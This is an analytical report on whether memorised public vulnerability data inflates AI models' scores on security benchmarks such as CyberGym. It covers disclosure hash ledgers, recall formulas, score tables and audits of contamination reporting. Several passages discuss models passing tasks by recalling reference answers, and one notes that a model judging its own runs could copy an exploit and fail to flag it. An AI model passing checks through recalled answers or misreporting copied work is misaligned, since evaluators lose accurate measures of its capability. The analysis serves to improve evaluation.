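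A match shows that the document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since. Carlini and colleagues note that it proves nothing else about the contents, and that the file could even have been empty. A commitment cannot show that a model wrote the report, that the flaw is real, or that nobody else had found it. It helps with the contamination question because of its date. If the hash was published before any public record of the flaw, the company must have known about the flaw from a private source, which could plausibly be a discovery by its model.

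A hash commitment is evidence of who knew of a flaw first only if outsiders can trust its date. The FreeBSD record dates the commitment to 20 March 2026, but the hashed document contains a creation time of 14 May, so the hash can't be older than that. By then the fix had been public for seven weeks, so this commitment is not evidence of who knew first. The credit in FreeBSD's own commit is much better evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that its commitment dates come from internal records and can be earlier than the hashes.

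A copy of the full ledger saved by an outside party would show that every entry in it existed by the date of the copy. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) recorded on 23 May that the dashboard was online and listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. The message confirms that the page existed by that day, but not which hashes it contained.

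The ledger also lets readers see which entries failed, even when Anthropic never reveals what the findings were. The company promises never to remove a hash, and it marks an entry as withdrawn or duplicate when a finding fails. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries among 2,736.

### From zero-day to training data

A zero-day can no longer be used to rule out recall once its details are public. After Anthropic's disclosure period for a finding closes, the company normally publishes its analysis, the location of the flaw, and the hashed document, which often includes steps for reproducing the flaw. A model trained on this material could identify the same flaw in an old copy of the software from memory.

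The FreeBSD flaw shows how the change depends on the model. Its fix became public on 26 March 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic says was trained on data up to January 2026, could still be tested fairly on the unpatched code, provided the company had not used its private records in later training, but a model with an April cutoff could not. The original discovery remains good evidence about Mythos Preview, but nobody can repeat it with newer models.

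A tester who wants similar evidence about a new model has to use it to search current software for flaws that are still unknown. If the new model finds fewer than Mythos Preview did, this may be because earlier models left fewer to find.

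## How much of the rise in scores recall could explain

CyberGym has a long series of scores on one fixed set of published vulnerabilities. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of them, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1%. By then every flaw in the set had been public for almost a year, so some of the rise could come from memory. Nobody has measured how much, but we can calculate how many answers a model would have to remember for recall to explain the whole rise.

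### CyberGym scores since 2025

The table lists scores roughly in the order the models were released. Wang and colleagues tested the first two models and Anthropic tested the rest. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the original score for Claude Opus 4.6, and the news site gentic.news gives the revised score for Opus 4.6 and the score for Opus 4.7.

| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
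| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 22.0% (300 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6%, later revised to 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% |

These scores come from different test setups. Wang and colleagues used the OpenHands agent program and left Sonnet 4's extended reasoning off, though turning it on raised the score only slightly. Anthropic used its own agent program for Mythos Preview, according to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026). For Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, Anthropic made one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, with misuse safeguards turned off.

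The setup can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6's score rose by seven points when Anthropic revised the setup. In a patching experiment, Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 how to build and test each project, and the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. That change is bigger than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although it was measured on only 25 flaws. Training choices matter too. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skills during training, which may be why that model did no better than its predecessor.

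Anthropic did not test Claude Opus 5 on CyberGym, and in September 2026 it retired the benchmark from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 "due to saturation", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

### A simple model of recall

Suppose a model solves a fraction r of the tasks by recall and solves the rest at its true rate s, the rate it would achieve without remembering any answers. Its observed score S is then:

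S = r + (1 − r)s, so r = (S − s) / (1 − s)

Now assume that Opus 4.6's 66.6% owed nothing to recall and that Mythos Preview was no more skilled. For recall alone to explain the rise:

r = (0.831 − 0.666) / (1 − 0.666) = 0.165 / 0.334 ≈ 0.49

Mythos Preview solved about 250 more tasks than Opus 4.6. For recall to explain that whole gain, Mythos Preview would have had to recall the answers to roughly 740 tasks, about half the benchmark, because it would have solved two-thirds of those tasks without recall.

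The value of r depends on the baseline. It falls to about 0.35 if the baseline is Opus 4.6's revised score of 73.8%, and is 0.79 if the baseline is Sonnet 4's 17.9%.

If Opus 4.6 also recalled some answers, Mythos Preview would have had to recall even more. The formula for the failure rate is (1 − r)(1 − s), and the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. If s stayed the same, the share of answers not recalled, 1 − r, must also have roughly halved. For example, if Opus 4.6 recalled 20% of the answers, Mythos Preview would have had to recall about 60%.

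Recall on that scale seems unlikely, because Claude Fable 5 reproduced only 15.1% of the code blocks in the *BOBA* study. If Mythos Preview recalled 15% of CyberGym's answers, it would have solved about 80% of the tasks without recall, and recall would account for three of the 16.5 points. The comparison is rough because the models and material differ, but CyberGym's crashing inputs are probably harder to memorise than code.

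### If the recalled tasks are mostly easy

The formula assumes that recall is independent of difficulty, so that a model is as likely to remember the answer to a hard task as to an easy one. To drop that assumption, let q be the share of recalled tasks that the model could have solved without memory, and let s be its true rate across the whole benchmark. Then:

S = s + r(1 − q), so r = (S − s) / (1 − q)

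When q equals s, the answer is the same as before. The table shows how much recall would be needed to explain the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% at other values of q.

| Recalled tasks the model could have solved anyway (q) | Share of the benchmark it must recall (r) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 33.0% |
| 66.6% | 49.4% |
| 75% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 82.5% |
| 90% | Impossible |

If 80% of the tasks that Mythos Preview remembered were ones it could have solved without recall, recall could explain the whole rise only if the model remembered nearly every task it solved. If the share were 90%, recall could not explain the whole rise. The tasks that the model could solve without recall make up only 66.6% of the benchmark, so remembered tasks could make up at most 74% of it, and recall could add at most 7.4 points.

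The recalled tasks are probably easier than average, because short crashing inputs are easier to memorise and easier to find. But a few hard flaws have detailed public write-ups, and recall could help most with those. If recall helped only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed, recalling 16.5% of the benchmark would be enough to explain the rise in scores. Anthropic reports only totals, but results for individual tasks would help to settle the question, because gains concentrated on long binary inputs would be hard to attribute to recall.

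A model can also remember only part of a task, such as the patch. If it succeeded on 90% of such tasks, and they were of average difficulty, r would have to be 0.165 / (0.9 − 0.666), or about 0.71.

Anthropic's figures for crashes of any kind allow a rough test of the simple model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the program in 79.3% of tasks and reproduced the intended flaw in 65.2%, so it caused only the wrong crash in 14.1%. Mythos Preview crashed the program in 97.1% of tasks and caused only the wrong crash in 14.0%. A correctly remembered reference input would trigger the intended flaw, so if recall explained the whole improvement over Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks with only the wrong crash should have fallen to about 7%.

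That share hardly changed, while tasks with no crash at all fell from 20.7% to 2.9%. This is evidence against recall spread evenly across the benchmark, but it does not rule out recall concentrated on the tasks where Sonnet 4.6 caused no crash.

### Effects on trends, levels and rankings

Contamination distorts a trend when newer models have seen more of the answers. If three successive models could each solve 50% of the tasks without recall, but recalled 0%, 20% and 40% of the answers, their scores would rise from 50% to 60% to 70%.

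The share of CyberGym flaws published before a model's cutoff can have grown only slightly since Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues had more than 50 post-cutoff flaws for some models, but Sonnet 4 was not one of them, so at most 50 of the 1,507 flaws, or about 3%, were too new for it to have seen. All 1,507 were published before Opus 4.5's cutoff. Flaws published after Sonnet 4's cutoff could therefore account for only about three percentage points of the rise from 17.9% to 83.1%.

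Recall could still have increased in other ways. CyberGym has been online since June 2025, so later models may have trained on the benchmark as well as on the original records. Larger models also tend to memorise more. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion.

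Anthropic's Firefox 147 test is a clearer example of a trend that contamination could distort. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 70.8% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 88.4%, and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%. Only Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff (June 2026) after the release of the fixes.

The simple formula can understate how much of the last step recall could explain, because it treats the 250 attempts as separate tasks, while almost all of Mythos Preview's exploits relied on the same two bugs. The formula gives r ≈ 0.83, which makes recall look implausible, but a model that recalled how to exploit one of those bugs could use that knowledge in most of its attempts. There is no public evidence that Mythos 5.1 did so. It also did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's search for flaws in fully patched software, gaining full control of 17 targets compared with 13.

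When all the models recall the same share of answers, contamination mainly raises their scores, but it also makes progress look smaller. If two models have true rates of 50% and 70% and both recall 20% of the answers, they score 60% and 76%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16.

Rankings can change when models differ in how much they recall. A model with a true rate of 70% that recalls 5% of the answers scores 71.5%, while a weaker model with a true rate of 65% that recalls 30% scores 75.5%. Developers choose their own training data, so recall is more likely to distort a comparison between companies than one between similar models from the same company.

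The ranking of Anthropic's own models can also change from one test to another. On CyberGym, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 scored 12.5 points lower than the older Sonnet 4.6. But when the two models searched fully patched software for flaws, Sonnet 5 caused crashes on 54.5% of targets and Sonnet 4.6 on only 31.6%. Greater recall by Sonnet 4.6 could produce this pattern, but that is unlikely because the newer model has probably seen at least as much. A difference in agent programs may matter more, since Anthropic notes that at least one of the patched-software results came from an older agent program.

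Small amounts of recall matter most near the top of the scale. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview on CyberGym by about ten tasks, a gap that chance alone could produce. The security company depthfirst found tasks in which the description, the patch and the reference answer did not agree. A model that remembers the reference input would pass such a task, even though a skilled model that follows the description may fail. Even without contamination, models with similar scores near the maximum can differ in skill, as Epoch AI found when it compared exploit writing by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

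### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published some analysis of contamination, but the known examples concern other kinds of test. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that model's system card details efforts to limit contamination, and the AI software company Vellum describes a contamination analysis for SWE-bench, the benchmark of ordinary software bugs. Anthropic does not mention contamination in the CyberGym sections for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, or in its description of the four security capability tests it ran on Mythos 5.1, three of which use known flaws.

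Readers cannot easily correct for this themselves. Anthropic describes the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, one of those tests, as "post-2024" in the card for Mythos 5 and "post-2023" in the card for Mythos 5.1, although one of them has a 2023 identifier, CVE-2023-6702. Readers cannot tell from either description how many of the 41 became public after a given model's cutoff.

ExploitGym instructs its AI judge to reject copied exploits, but in Anthropic's runs the model being tested acts as its own judge. A model that cannot distinguish what it remembers from what it worked out could therefore copy an exploit and then fail to recognise the copy when judging it.

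### The audit of 41 documents

The gap extends beyond Anthropic and beyond security tests. Angulo and colleagues had two people from outside the project record what 41 documents on AI evaluations disclosed. After exclusions, 38 remained: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. The coders looked for eight items, including each of the five types of contamination, and marked each as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable.

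No document addressed all five types of contamination. Only 5% fully reported a control for direct contamination, and none fully reported one for derivative contamination, the type that affects any benchmark built from published vulnerabilities. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any item.

The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded five documents twice, the two sets of answers agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.84.

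Some of the low agreement scores are less worrying than they look. For derivative contamination, the coders gave the same answer for 79% of documents, but almost every answer was "absent", so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The coders disagreed more seriously about acquired contamination, often over whether the item applied at all. Depending on how their disputes are settled, between 0% and 45% of the relevant documents fully reported a control for acquired contamination. For derivative contamination, the figure is 0% however the disputes are settled.

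The coders assessed only the first capability score in each document, which might not come from a security test. A system card could therefore contain a careful analysis of contamination in SWE-bench that the coders did not count. The audit is good evidence that documents rarely address contamination for a typical score, but it does not show how often developers address it for their security tests.

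### What a score report needs

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each published score. It records results for different groups of tasks, the agent program and the effort allowed, and whether others can generate fresh test items. Whoever fills it in marks each type of contamination "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". They should explain any "unknown" with a reason: nobody outside the developer could check, the tester did not check, or the answer is confidential.

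Le and colleagues propose a checklist for patching benchmarks. It covers the exact prompts, the agent's tools and network access, the source code's origin and the removal of leaked answers from it, the grading method, and an analysis of failures. Reporting these items would expose most opportunities for the agent to look up the answers. But the checklist omits training cutoffs and the dates the fixes became public, so a tester could complete it without revealing that the model might have trained on every patch.

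The following table lists the facts a reader needs about a benchmark built from published vulnerabilities. The last column shows which of them Anthropic gives in its CyberGym section for Mythos 5.

| Fact | What it helps a reader judge | Given for Mythos 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff, and the date of the newest material in later training | Which records the model could have seen | No |
| Dates when the fixes, crashing inputs and write-ups became public | Which tasks were exposed | No |
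| Scores and task counts for exposed and unexposed flaws | Whether exposure is linked to higher scores, and how precise the comparison is | No, and the benchmark has no unexposed flaws for this model |
| Number of tasks and attempts | Whether two scores are comparable | Yes: 1,507 tasks, one attempt each |
| Agent program, prompt, reasoning effort and spending limit | Whether a higher score reflects the model or the setup | No |
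| Network access, version history and other files within the agent's reach | Whether the agent could look up answers | No |
| How reviewers checked transcripts, what they found and how they scored those cases | How often lookup or openly stated recall occurred | No |
| Results on altered or private versions of the tasks | Whether success depends on familiar code | No |

Only the developer can fully answer the first item for a closed model. An outside tester can supply the others, although collecting unexposed flaws and private tasks may take months.
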